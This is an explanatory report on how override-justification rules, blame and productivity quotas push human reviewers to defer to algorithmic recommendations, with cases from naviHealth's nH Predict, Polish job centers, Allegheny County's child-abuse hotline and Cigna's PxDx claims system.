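naviHealth had reasons to want shorter stays apart from profit. Patrick Conway, who ran the UnitedHealth unit responsible for naviHealth, argued that people would generally rather be at home. One former coordinator agreed and pointed out that going home also lowers the risk of infection. In 2022 Conway and colleagues reported that naviHealth saved an average of more than 20% per episode of care. But a count of days can't distinguish between a patient who stays because the nursing home wants the income and one who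 stays because he still can't climb his own stairs.

Coordinators talk to patients and read therapists' notes, so accuracy alone is a weak reason to hold them so close to the prediction. The limit Ross and Herman described also restricted only how far stays could exceed the prediction. If a case manager's patients were predicted to stay a total of 100 days, they could stay 101, but nothing in Ross and Herman's account suggests that the case manager would be in trouble if the total were 90, even if some patients had left too soon.

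### How pressure on coordinators could affect physicians' decisions

UnitedHealth Group says that coordinators can't deny anyone care. It says they use nH Predict to schedule reviews and to plan a patient's discharge, for instance by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment in time. According to the company, only physicians deny coverage, and they do so by applying Medicare's criteria to the individual patient, without relying on nH Predict. The company therefore argued that coordinators' performance goals could not show how physicians made their decisions, and it asked the court not to make it hand over records of those goals.

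The physicians' independence would be an important protection, but coordinators still influence what the physicians decide and when. Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, said in her sworn statement that nH Predict helps set the dates when a coordinator collects the patient's records and either approves more days or refers the case, and that the coordinator sets the schedule using her own clinical judgment. Ross and Herman reported that naviHealth told coordinators to time these reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date nH Predict had projected. A patient who is still very ill should pass the review whenever it takes place, but he could lose coverage at every review.

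Coordinators also determine which cases a physician sees. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients due for review, the coordinators believe that 80 should stay. Without a target, they approve those 80 and refer the other 20, so the physicians can deny at most 20. With a target, they are nervous about approving the 20 longest of those 80 stays and refer them as well. If the physicians assess every case correctly, the extra referrals cause some delay but no wrongful denials, and UnitedHealth's argument holds. If they wrongly deny one in four of the extra cases, five patients lose coverage that they would otherwise have kept. The physicians apply the same standards with or without the target, and they may never have seen a prediction.

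naviHealth's rules for admissions give some idea of how much such referrals might matter. Until November 2023, its frontline reviewers could not approve nursing-facility care for most people who already lived permanently in nursing homes. They had to send these requests to a physician. A current employee and a former one told STAT that the physicians almost always denied them. naviHealth disputed this but said it did not know its denial rates, and it defended the referrals on the grounds that complex cases need a physician's expertise. Then it let frontline staff approve more of the requests themselves, after an internal review found that many did not need a physician. If the employees were right about the denials, many patients' chances of getting care had depended on whether a nurse was allowed to say yes.

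A target can also shorten a stay without any formal denial. One training document directed case managers to discuss the tentative discharge date with the patient on the first visit, and to talk again a day or two before the denial. A family that takes the tentative date as final may arrange to leave by then, and then no physician has to rule on the stay. If a nurse at the facility argued that a patient would be unsafe at home, case managers were to reply that the prediction was based on similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

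Pressure on coordinators doesn't explain every disputed denial. In 2021, coordinators in at least two states complained that physicians had cut off payment for patients whom the coordinators had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of the patients still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told staff that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." naviHealth said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains physicians to read all the documents. If the employees' account is accurate, the physician review that UnitedHealth relies on as a safeguard failed in these cases.

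It is also uncertain how much the predictions influenced physicians' decisions. Druga stated that naviHealth does not use nH Predict to deny care. She also stated that from 2019 until May 2023, staff who reviewed requests for admission ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request to a medical director. UnitedHealth's lawyers cited her declaration for the stronger claim that medical directors "never relied on" the program to deny these requests, but that claim does not appear in it.

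In 2019, a naviHealth medical director cited the algorithm's 16.6-day estimate while asserting that Frances Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, issued its denial two days later. It stopped paying on day 17, when medical notes showed that she couldn't dress herself or use the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative." The case shows that a physician's signature on a denial doesn't rule out the algorithm's influence. It is not direct evidence of what happened under UnitedHealth, which was not Walter's insurer and did not buy naviHealth until 2020.

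### *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth soon after STAT published its report on the 1% target. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the estate of Gene Lokken and seven other plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of medical professionals to deny care, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. The plaintiffs cite Ross and Herman's reporting for both the target and the discipline, so the complaint is not independent confirmation of either.

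In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He let two proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the contract's implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. UnitedHealth's insurance documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care, and the plaintiffs argue that an algorithm made them instead. In June 2025 Tunheim clarified that the contract claims cover only breaches of the terms in those documents.

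This leaves the lawsuit with the narrower question of whether clinical staff and physicians made the decisions, as the contract promised. A coordinator who follows a prediction because she fears for her job is still a member of the clinical staff, so UnitedHealth could win by showing that she and the physician who approved the denial made the decision, even if the target influenced them. The plaintiffs could use evidence of pressure to argue that the human decision was a formality, but they would need to connect that evidence to the promise in the contract.

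The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its post-acute care coordinators, including medical directors who make recommendations about such care, going back to November 2017. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins rejected UnitedHealth's argument that coordinators' goals were irrelevant, but she refused a broader request for the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees. The records could show whether goals and discipline changed after UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, began using naviHealth in July 2019, or after UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020.

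Even a complete personnel file may not show whether someone naviHealth fired had approved too many extra days. Julie Karger, a human resources director at UnitedHealth, stated that the files generally leave out managers' notes and informal reprimands. A dismissal may be coded only as "involuntary." Records of goals and pay should be more informative. UnitedHealth had already agreed to produce documents showing that it did not base medical directors' pay on how many requests they approved or denied, but that doesn't show how it rewarded coordinators.

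Elkins made no finding on whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to decide coverage, leaving that question for later in the case. In her March order, she still described the suit as a putative class action, meaning the court had not yet certified the plaintiffs to represent other patients. A September 1 docket entry from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) records no decision on certification. At that day's hearing, Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their expert witnesses. As of September 1, no court had found the allegations proven.

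Patients have filed a similar class action against Humana, another large insurer that hired naviHealth. Humana responded that it uses "augmented intelligence" among other tools but that only physicians deny care, which is much the same defense as UnitedHealth's.

### Error rates, denial rates and reversal rates

The most widely repeated number from the *Lokken* complaint is that nH Predict has a "90% error rate." The plaintiffs base this on their belief that over 90% of denials are reversed, either by the insurer on appeal or by an administrative law judge. The figure can only describe denials that patients appealed, because the others had no chance to be reversed on appeal. It also doesn't measure errors in the predictions, which would require comparing the predicted number of days with the number each patient needed.

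The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that number comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage. A later report from the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers received in June 2024. The insurers and their contractors denied 12% of the requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

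For every 1,000 requests, there were 120 denials, about 22 appeals and about 21 reversals, which left roughly 98 denials unchallenged. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17% of all denials were mistakes. If the unchallenged denials were also wrong as often as the appealed ones, the share was 95%. The true figure could be almost anywhere in between. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which would mean fewer mistakes among the unchallenged denials, but some of the sickest patients may have been too ill to appeal. HHS OIG concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed and raised concerns about the denials that nobody appealed.

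naviHealth handled half of all the requests and denied 14% of them. Insurers that processed requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. On appeal, insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own appealed denials, according to Becker's in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. naviHealth's patients may have differed from other patients, and HHS OIG recommended that Medicare officials look into the reasons for the variation.

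These figures all concern requests for admission, so they don't measure the accuracy of nH Predict. UnitedHealth says naviHealth stopped running the program for those requests in May 2023, more than a year before the period that HHS OIG studied, and the 1% target applied to length of stay after admission. However, the reversals bear on UnitedHealth's main defense. The company says a physician made every one of naviHealth's denials, yet the insurers reversed nearly all of those that patients appealed. Some reversals may have followed new medical records, but it is still hard to be confident that naviHealth's physicians would catch a case that a coordinator should have approved.

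The other prominent figure comes from *Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota summarized the report as finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But the insurer introduced the algorithm at the same time as it handed the reviews to naviHealth, so the staff and the rules changed too. Post-acute care also includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it has never used nH Predict. Elkins accepted this on the evidence before her.

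The increase can't be attributed to the deviation target either, because the known targets date from 2022 and 2023. A better test would be to follow the same coordinators as their limit fell from 3% to 1%, and see whether they referred more patients to physicians even though those patients were no healthier than the ones they had previously approved.

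## Having to justify an override but not an acceptance

Under *one-sided justification*, an institution requires its own staff to give reasons or get approval for overriding an algorithm's decision, but not for accepting it. Poland's job centers and a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania both had such a rule, and Kentucky applied a mild version to its judges. naviHealth placed a similar burden on nursing-home nurses. When a nurse objected to a discharge date, the company's case managers were supposed to ask why her patient would be any different from similar patients, but they did not have to show that the patient was the same.

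### Written reasons, approval, logs and blame

Writing a reason for an override takes the worker a few minutes, whether or not she is right. The reason is harder to write if she doesn't know how the software reached its result, because she can describe the case but can't point to the software's mistake.

Requiring approval for an override adds a wait and the possibility of refusal. Suppose a supervisor grants a share q of requests, and a refusal leaves the worker no worse or better off than accepting the recommendation, apart from the burden of asking. The burden c in the threshold formula then becomes c/q, because she has to ask 1/q times on average for each override that goes through. Suppose also that wrong overrides and wrong acceptances both carry a penalty of 10, and asking carries a burden of 1. If the supervisor always agrees, she will ask whenever she is more than 55% sure that the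 algorithm is wrong. If the supervisor grants one request in five, she needs to be 75% sure. If the supervisor grants one in ten, she never asks, and the supervisor may take her silence as agreement with the algorithm.

Hospitals call the strictest version of this requirement a hard stop. The software blocks an order, such as one for a dangerous combination of drugs, until someone with the authority releases it. This can protect a patient from a bad prescription, but it can also delay a drug she needs.

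When overrides are logged under workers' names, a manager can count them and compare the totals. A worker may therefore worry about her total even if she had a good reason for each override. If a case goes badly after an override, an investigator can find her name, the date and a written reason to criticize, whereas after an acceptance the investigator finds only the algorithm's output. Writing the reason can take time, and it can also expose her to a heavier penalty later.

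### Poland's job centers

Job centers in almost 350 Polish towns and cities used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, called profiles. The software used 24 pieces of information, 8 from the person's registration and the rest from an interview in which the adviser picked answers from fixed lists. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, about two thirds of people were placed in the second profile, which offered the widest choice of help. Around 30% were placed in the third, for people with serious difficulties such as disability or addiction, and the centers had little to offer them in practice.

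In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe software that recorded any change an adviser made to the profile and required a typed justification for it, but required no explanation if the adviser accepted the profile.

Advisers rarely overrode the system's result. AlgorithmWatch cites early statistics showing overrides in just under 1 in 100 cases, while *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) gives a later figure of below 4%. Both can be right, since the first covers only the early period, but the often-repeated "under 1%" shouldn't be used as the rate for the system's whole lifetime.

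The main reason AlgorithmWatch gives is that staff lacked the time to consider decisions in detail. They also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Typing a justification would have taken more time, and the record of changes would have made staff more afraid of repercussions. How much either contributed is unknown because there were no centers without the requirement to compare with. In many areas staff treated the computer's answer as final, while in others they used it as one part of a broader assessment. The software was the same everywhere, so local managers and habits must explain some of the difference.

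Accuracy was a weak reason to limit advisers' discretion here. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded that the profiling algorithm failed basic methodological standards. The ministry had tuned the scoring so that fixed shares of the unemployed would fall into each profile, and it had not estimated anyone's chances of finding work. An adviser who disagreed therefore had to explain in writing why a person did not belong in a category that had little statistical basis. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination, with single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to end up in the third profile.

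An adviser's willingness to override mattered all the more because the rules gave unemployed people no right to challenge the computer's decision or demand that a human intervene, though many complained through administrative law anyway. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because the government had decided which personal data the tool would use, when the constitution required parliament to do so by statute. The government then agreed to abolish profiling by December 2019. The ruling did not settle whether advisers are really in charge of a decision if they have to explain themselves whenever they disagree with the computer but never when they agree.

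### High scores at Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016 to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool uses county records to score each report from 1 to 20. Higher scores mean a greater risk that the child will later enter foster care. A call screener takes the report, runs the tool and makes a recommendation to a supervisor, who decides. Investigation was officially mandatory for scores of 18 or more, and a supervisor who wanted not to investigate had to go through an override process that included a written explanation.

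Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors there. The workers often had information that the tool lacked. They overrode one high score that seemed to reflect the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. They also saw scores climb because separated parents kept reporting each other during a custody dispute. One supervisor objected to high scores for teenagers whose only reported problem was skipping school.

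Several workers nevertheless felt that they should not disagree with the tool too often. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how frequently staff overrode the mandatory investigations. The workers did not know whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but sensed that they had crossed an unspoken line in some months. Some told Kawakami and colleagues that they sometimes agreed with the tool against their own judgment. One described helping a screener who asked whether she had to assign a high-scoring report with no safety concerns, and explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool."

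The written explanation discouraged overrides too. The tool's designers had intended it to slow people down and make them reflect, but the workers found it tedious and of little value. They could also use the text box to report a faulty score, but several had given up doing so. One supervisor said nobody usually acknowledged the feedback. Other workers got replies explaining why the score was right.

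The county had told staff little about how the tool worked because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. The precaution was reasonable, but it left supervisors to argue against scores they didn't understand. One supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 on a second run with no apparent change in the inputs.

Accepting a score could also bring complaints. Caseworkers had to investigate every report that supervisors assigned, and they sometimes objected to visits that seemed pointless. They couldn't see the score, so a supervisor who had assigned a case because of it had trouble explaining why. One screener guessed that the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers if staff always followed the tool. Some workers wanted help justifying an accepted score to the people affected. The official process didn't require any such justification, although an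 investigation is a serious intrusion into a family's life.

Allegheny County's own account is more favorable. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), from the county's Department of Human Services, states that supervisors override the tool "regularly." The department's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports that screeners use it with caution and regard it as extra information, not as a replacement for professional judgment. Both accounts can be true, since a supervisor can override many scores and still yield to pressure to accept a few she would rather have rejected. Kawakami and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the county's workers reliably caught faulty scores. Their thirteen interviews can show that pressure changed some decisions, but not how many, or whether those decisions turned out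 worse.

### What a recommendation does to the cost of a mistake

A supervisor can give in to the score without believing it. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a mistake is worse for the decision-maker if she made it against a recommendation. To apply this to the hotline with made-up numbers, suppose an unnecessary investigation does 1 unit of harm and a missed case of abuse does 4, and let p be the probability that the child is in danger. A supervisor who wants to minimize harm will decline to investigate if 4p is no more than 1 − p, that is, if p is 20% or less.

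Now suppose the tool recommends an investigation, and the supervisor expects extra blame, Δ, if she declines and the child comes to harm. She will decline only if

p ≤ 1 / (1 + 4 + Δ).

If Δ is 5, the limit falls to 10%. The county will then investigate families whose risk is between 10% and 20%, even though the supervisor herself judges that these investigations do more harm than good. The tool's recommendation may also be evidence that the child is in danger, in which case it should raise p. The lower limit is a separate effect that would remain even if the recommendation contained no new information.

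In Kentucky, by contrast, the recommendation favored release. Judges became more lenient even though they could override it with a few spoken words. Albright attributes this to the protection from blame that the recommendation gave them if a release went wrong.

The same arithmetic shows how a recommendation can change a judge's decisions by protecting her from blame. Suppose she gives a weight of 1 to needlessly jailing someone and 4 to releasing someone who then commits a crime, including the blame she expects for it. She releases defendants whose risk is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the legislature's recommendation lowers the second weight from 4 to 2 by reducing that blame, her limit rises to 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. She now releases a defendant with a 25% risk whom she would have jailed before, even though she has learned nothing new about him.

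An extra penalty for jailing people needlessly would have the same effect. If going against a release recommendation adds 1 to the penalty for that mistake, the judge's limit is (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 4), which is also 33%. Her decisions alone don't show whether she is protected for following the recommendation or punished for rejecting it. Protection is the more plausible explanation in Kentucky, because a court never finds out how a jailed defendant would have behaved and so will rarely have grounds to blame the judge for jailing him. *Better Together?* (2025), which reports a randomized trial of algorithmic support in child protection, classes Albright's study among those that identify effects at a specific cutoff. Albright's main estimate therefore applies to defendants near that cutoff, and judges may have responded differently to those further from it.

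Because only overrides have to be justified, whoever writes the recommendation determines which decisions need explaining. In Allegheny County, a supervisor had to justify not investigating a family, while in Kentucky a judge had to justify detaining a defendant when the law presumed release.

We can use an example in McLaughlin and Spiess to work out how much useful knowledge this pressure wastes. The hotline supervisor and the software each have one clue about a report. The clues are independent numbers between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the child is in danger if they add up to 1 or more. The software recommends an investigation when its clue is above 0.5. The supervisor sees this recommendation but not the software's clue. For simplicity, we assume that missing a child in danger does as much harm as investigating when the child is safe.

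| How the supervisor decides | Mistakes per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|
| Without the software | 250 |
| With recommendations, no extra blame | 125 |
| A missed danger costs her three times as much after she rejects "investigate" | 141 |
| She never rejects "investigate" | 188 |
| She never rejects either recommendation | 250 |

With no extra blame, the supervisor rejects a recommendation to investigate when her own clue is 0.25 or less, and the two clues together halve the number of mistakes. If the penalty for a missed danger triples, she rejects it only when her clue is 0.125 or less. If she never rejects a recommendation, the software in effect decides alone, and the benefit of having two sources of information is lost. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in other settings a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than no recommendation at all, which could not happen if people used it purely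 as information.

They suggest changing the software to make the more intimidating recommendation less often, so that fewer cases carry the extra blame, or to give no recommendation in doubtful cases. If the software in the example divided its clues into three equal bands and gave no recommendation in the middle one, a supervisor under no extra blame would make 83 mistakes instead of 125. A supervisor who never rejects "investigate" would make 111 instead of 188, so the change helps more when the pressure is strong. This assumes that nobody blames her for what she does when the software gives no recommendation.

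The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes a high-risk protocol, a low-risk protocol for scores of 1 to 12 when all the children are at least 7, and a middle category with no protocol for the remaining reports. Staff still see a score for reports in the middle category, and McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people can treat a risk score as an implied recommendation. They show that withholding borderline scores entirely can improve decisions if the reduction in pressure outweighs the information lost.

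Physicians may face this kind of pressure from the courts as well as from their employers. A doctor defending a malpractice claim needs to show that she followed accepted norms of practice, and McLaughlin and Spiess expect a bad outcome to draw more scrutiny if she went against an algorithmic standard. By the same reasoning, following the software should not always reduce a doctor's legal risk, because a doctor who accepts a recommendation for an unusual dose may be departing from the norm. As more doctors adopt a tool, following it may become the norm, which would make rejecting it riskier even if the tool has not improved.

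Writing down a reason only partly protects a doctor or judge. Official evaluations of judges assess the reasoning in their written opinions, not how individual cases turned out. But the evaluators often know the outcome, and McLaughlin and Spiess note that this may influence how they view the reasoning. For example, a careful explanation for releasing a defendant can look careless to a reader who knows that the defendant went on to commit another crime.

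### The case for asking for reasons

An agency can still have good reasons to want an explanation. If a hotline supervisor declines to investigate a high-scoring report because she is tired or dislikes the software, a child may remain in danger. Having to write down a reason based on the child's safety might make her notice that she doesn't have one. The explanation is also useful to a colleague who later receives another report about the same family.

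Reasons can also help an agency correct the algorithm. If twenty supervisors write that a score rose because of a custody dispute, the developers have a pattern to investigate. According to Kawakami and colleagues, the county added broad categories of allegation to its model in 2018 because workers wanted the score to reflect what the caller had reported. That is a good reason to listen to staff, but it doesn't show that the override form persuaded the county. If nobody uses the reasons staff give, the form still discourages overrides because it takes time to fill in, and the agency learns nothing from it.

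The effect of deterring overrides depends on which ones it prevents. Suppose an office receives 1,000 recommendations, of which 80 are wrong. Its staff override 40 recommendations, 30 of them correctly and 10 by mistake. They also accept the other 50 wrong recommendations, so the office makes 60 mistakes. If a new justification form stopped half of the correct overrides and half of the mistaken ones, staff would accept 65 wrong recommendations and make 5 mistaken overrides, for a total of 70 mistakes. If the form instead stopped all 10 mistaken overrides and only 5 of the correct ones, the total would fall to 55.

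Mistaken overrides decline in both cases. A manager who reads only the override forms would conclude that the policy had worked, even when the office was making more mistakes than before. Someone has to examine acceptances too to find out whether total mistakes rose or fell.

### Reasons for a random sample of decisions

An agency could ask for reasons for a random sample of all decisions, both acceptances and overrides. If each explanation takes 10 minutes, sampling 4% of decisions in the same office would take about as much writing time as requiring a form for every override, before the form deters anyone from overriding.

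| | Reasons for every override | Reasons for a random 4% of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations written | 40 | 40 on average |
| Expected writing time per override | 10 minutes | 24 seconds |
| Expected writing time per acceptance | None | 24 seconds |
| Mistaken overrides examined | All 10 | 0.4 on average |
| Wrong acceptances examined | None of 50 | 2 on average |

Under random sampling, a worker can't save herself any writing by agreeing with the algorithm. She also has a reason to think about her acceptances, since she may have to defend one. The software would have to select the cases after the decision, because a worker who knew in advance which cases would need an explanation could accept those recommendations.

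The disadvantage is that the office would examine very few overrides, and small samples are unreliable. A given month's sample would have a 13% chance of containing none of the 50 wrong acceptances. Over a year of similar months, the office could expect to examine 24 wrong acceptances, enough to start estimating how often staff accept bad advice. It would also need a way to recognize a wrong acceptance, which is hard when an outcome is missing or takes years to appear.

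As a compromise, the office could ask for reasons after half of the overrides and 2% of the acceptances. It would still collect about 39 explanations, which on average would cover 5 of the 10 mistaken overrides and one wrong acceptance. Explaining decisions would take an average of 5 minutes per override and 12 seconds per acceptance, so some pressure to agree would remain, but about half as much as before. For decisions that could be fatal, such as declining to investigate a report about an infant, an agency might reasonably want a reason every time, whether the supervisor follows the score or rejects it.

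These are design calculations, not trial results, and they cover only the written justifications. If managers count each worker's overrides, or look for someone to blame only when a worker has overridden the software, staff will still have a reason to accept recommendations they think are wrong.

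## Productivity quotas that leave no time to disagree

A quota of cases per hour or day can make overrides rare even if it includes no rule about them. Accepting a recommendation may take only a glance and a click, while disagreeing means reading the file, checking the facts and writing up a different decision, so a worker who disagrees often falls behind.

### How many overrides fit into a shift

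Suppose accepting a recommendation takes a minutes, overriding it takes b minutes, and the quota leaves an average of t minutes per case. A worker who overrides a share s of her cases spends an average of (1 − s) × a + s × b minutes on each. She meets the quota only if this is no more than t, which rearranges to

s ≤ (t − a) / (b − a).

The table applies the formula to a 480-minute shift in which accepting takes 6 minutes and overriding takes 20.

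| Cases per shift | Average minutes per case | Largest possible override share | Overrides that fit into the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20 | 100% | 24 |
| 40 | 12 | 43% | 17 |
| 60 | 8 | 14% | 8 |
| 75 | 6.4 | 3% | 2 |
| 80 | 6 | 0% | 0 |

Raising the quota from 60 cases to 75 increases output by a quarter but leaves the worker time for only two overrides instead of eight. If the software is wrong in one case out of ten, the worker has time to correct every mistake under the lower quota but fewer than a third under the higher one.

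Even these limits are generous, because they assume she knows which cases to look into. She also has to check some recommendations that turn out to be right. Suppose a careful check takes 12 minutes, writing up an override takes another 8, and she finds a mistake in one check out of four. With 60 cases, she can check 15 and override about four, or 6% of her cases. With 75 cases, she can check about four and override one.

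A worker could still find time to disagree with the algorithm by skipping breaks or working late without pay, and a quota that nobody enforces wouldn't limit her. An employer could also credit her with 20 minutes for an override and 6 for an acceptance, so that disagreeing no longer put her behind. Some workers might then override easy cases to get the extra time, so the employer would have to check the overrides.

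### Cigna's PxDx system

The American health insurer Cigna has a claims system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. An algorithm checks whether the test or treatment on a claim is one that Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis. In a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, former employees said that when it wasn't, Cigna's medical directors, who are physicians, signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Many states require a physician to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

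Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. They may have reviewed a few claims carefully, but if reading a file takes five minutes, they could have read at most 1,200 of the 300,000 files, or 0.4%, even if they spent no time on the others.

One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, roughly 3,000 per working day. At 1.2 seconds each, a day's denials take an hour. Reading 1% of the files for five minutes each would have added two and a half hours a day.

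Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard that showed how fast they cleared PxDx cases, but ProPublica does not describe a quota. The lack of time seems to have come from the system's design. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created it, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He said that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors. A denial processed the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests on the PxDx list, so Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay the claims.

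Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them. The company says the system pays correctly coded claims automatically, which leaves medical directors more time for complex reviews. It also told Becker's (*Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*) that the reviews happen after patients receive care, and that a denial costs patients nothing extra if they used in-network providers. Automatic payment would explain fast approvals, but not how a doctor could examine a denial in 1.2 seconds.

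ProPublica's main example is Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland whom Cigna refused to reimburse for a $350 vitamin D test. The test had confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that the test was medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna had estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so complaints would reveal few mistakes of this kind.

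Cigna members filed a class action in July 2023. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), it accused the company of wrongly delegating its duty to evaluate claims to PxDx. The plaintiffs' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna promised that a medical director would judge medical necessity, when the directors were not involved in reviewing claims. The plaintiffs are suing under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, to recover denied payments and stop the practice. Cigna asked the court to dismiss this version too, arguing that the plaintiffs had assumed PxDx was an "illegal scheme" without offering facts to show it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*.

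Cigna has also questioned whether PxDx handled the original plaintiffs' claims at all. Suzanne Kisting-Leung sued over an ultrasound her doctor ordered because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer, but Cigna told Healthcare Finance News that ultrasounds are typically not subject to PxDx. Medical Economics (2023) quotes the company as saying it could not confirm that PxDx had affected the plaintiffs. The complaint contains the plaintiffs' allegations, not findings by a court.

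### The productivity dashboard

Cigna also measured how quickly medical directors worked on cases outside PxDx. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, who reviewed cases that nurses had flagged for denial or were unsure about. The recommendations she reviewed came from people, so her case is evidence about quotas, not about deference to software. The time pressure to agree is the same, because she could agree with a nurse far more quickly than she could investigate the case.

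Cigna gave more than 70 doctors a monthly dashboard comparing their output. It listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a prior authorization, a request to approve treatment in advance. Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took, but Day and others understood it as a maximum. Each doctor also had a score, which Cigna would not explain. The reporters multiplied the number of cases of each type by that type's handle time and divided the total by the hours the doctor worked. This reproduced 87% of the scores exactly and nearly all the others to within two percentage points.

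In October 2020 Cigna put Day on a performance plan that required a score of at least 70% and warned that she could lose her job. By the reporters' formula, a doctor who handled only prior authorizations would need to finish 84 in eight hours, or one every 5.7 minutes, to score 70%. If agreeing with the nurse took 3 minutes and disagreeing took 15, the doctor could disagree in at most 23% of cases. At a score of 100%, the limit would be 8%.

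Day, who retired in 2022, said she kept checking the files carefully and caught serious mistakes. One nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of a patient's neck when the injury was to the hip. Another had listed a newborn's mother as the patient. Day said that some of her colleagues kept pace by pasting in the denial the nurse had written, which doctors called "click and close."

Cigna said it had never heard of the phrase and would not tolerate the practice. The company described the dashboard as mainly a staffing tool and said managers might also use it to discuss a doctor whose figures differed greatly from her peers'. It denied that pay depended on handle times. But in a 2019 email, Day's boss told her that transaction volume was one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards.

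Cigna also argued that speed could not be an incentive to deny care, because "it would be far quicker to approve all claims." It said denials need deeper review, a letter and sometimes a call to the patient's doctor. Day and another former medical director said denying was faster because the nurse had already supplied the wording. Which decision is faster probably depends on what the nurse recommended. A quota favors whichever decision takes the fewest steps, so it can encourage approvals in one office and denials in another.

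Cigna's better argument is that patients need quick answers. Prior authorization requests are often urgent, and a doctor who spends an hour on one file delays the next patient's treatment. Still, Day got no credit on the dashboard for catching a mistake, and she said nobody would tell her how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions.

### Time pressure in experiments

A reviewer in a hurry may also fail to notice that a recommendation is wrong. The reviewer then has no private disagreement for even an anonymous staff survey to reveal. Researchers have studied how often this happens by giving people AI advice with and without a time limit.

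In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, repeated the task with an AI system's estimates. Each time, half of the images had a 10-second countdown. The researchers measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely). Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference of just under half a standard deviation.

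| | Average error without AI | Average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 points | 11.7 points |
| 10-second countdown | 15.3 points | 12.2 points |

Hurried experts with the AI made smaller errors on average than unhurried experts without it, so relying on advice when time is short can be sensible if the advice is good. The countdown also did not make experts more likely to abandon a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. This happened in 7% of assessments in both conditions, counting a judgment as correct if the estimate fell on the right side of a 25% threshold used for DNA sequencing. In these cases, the average error was 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it, but each condition had only 19 such cases, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test the difference for significance.

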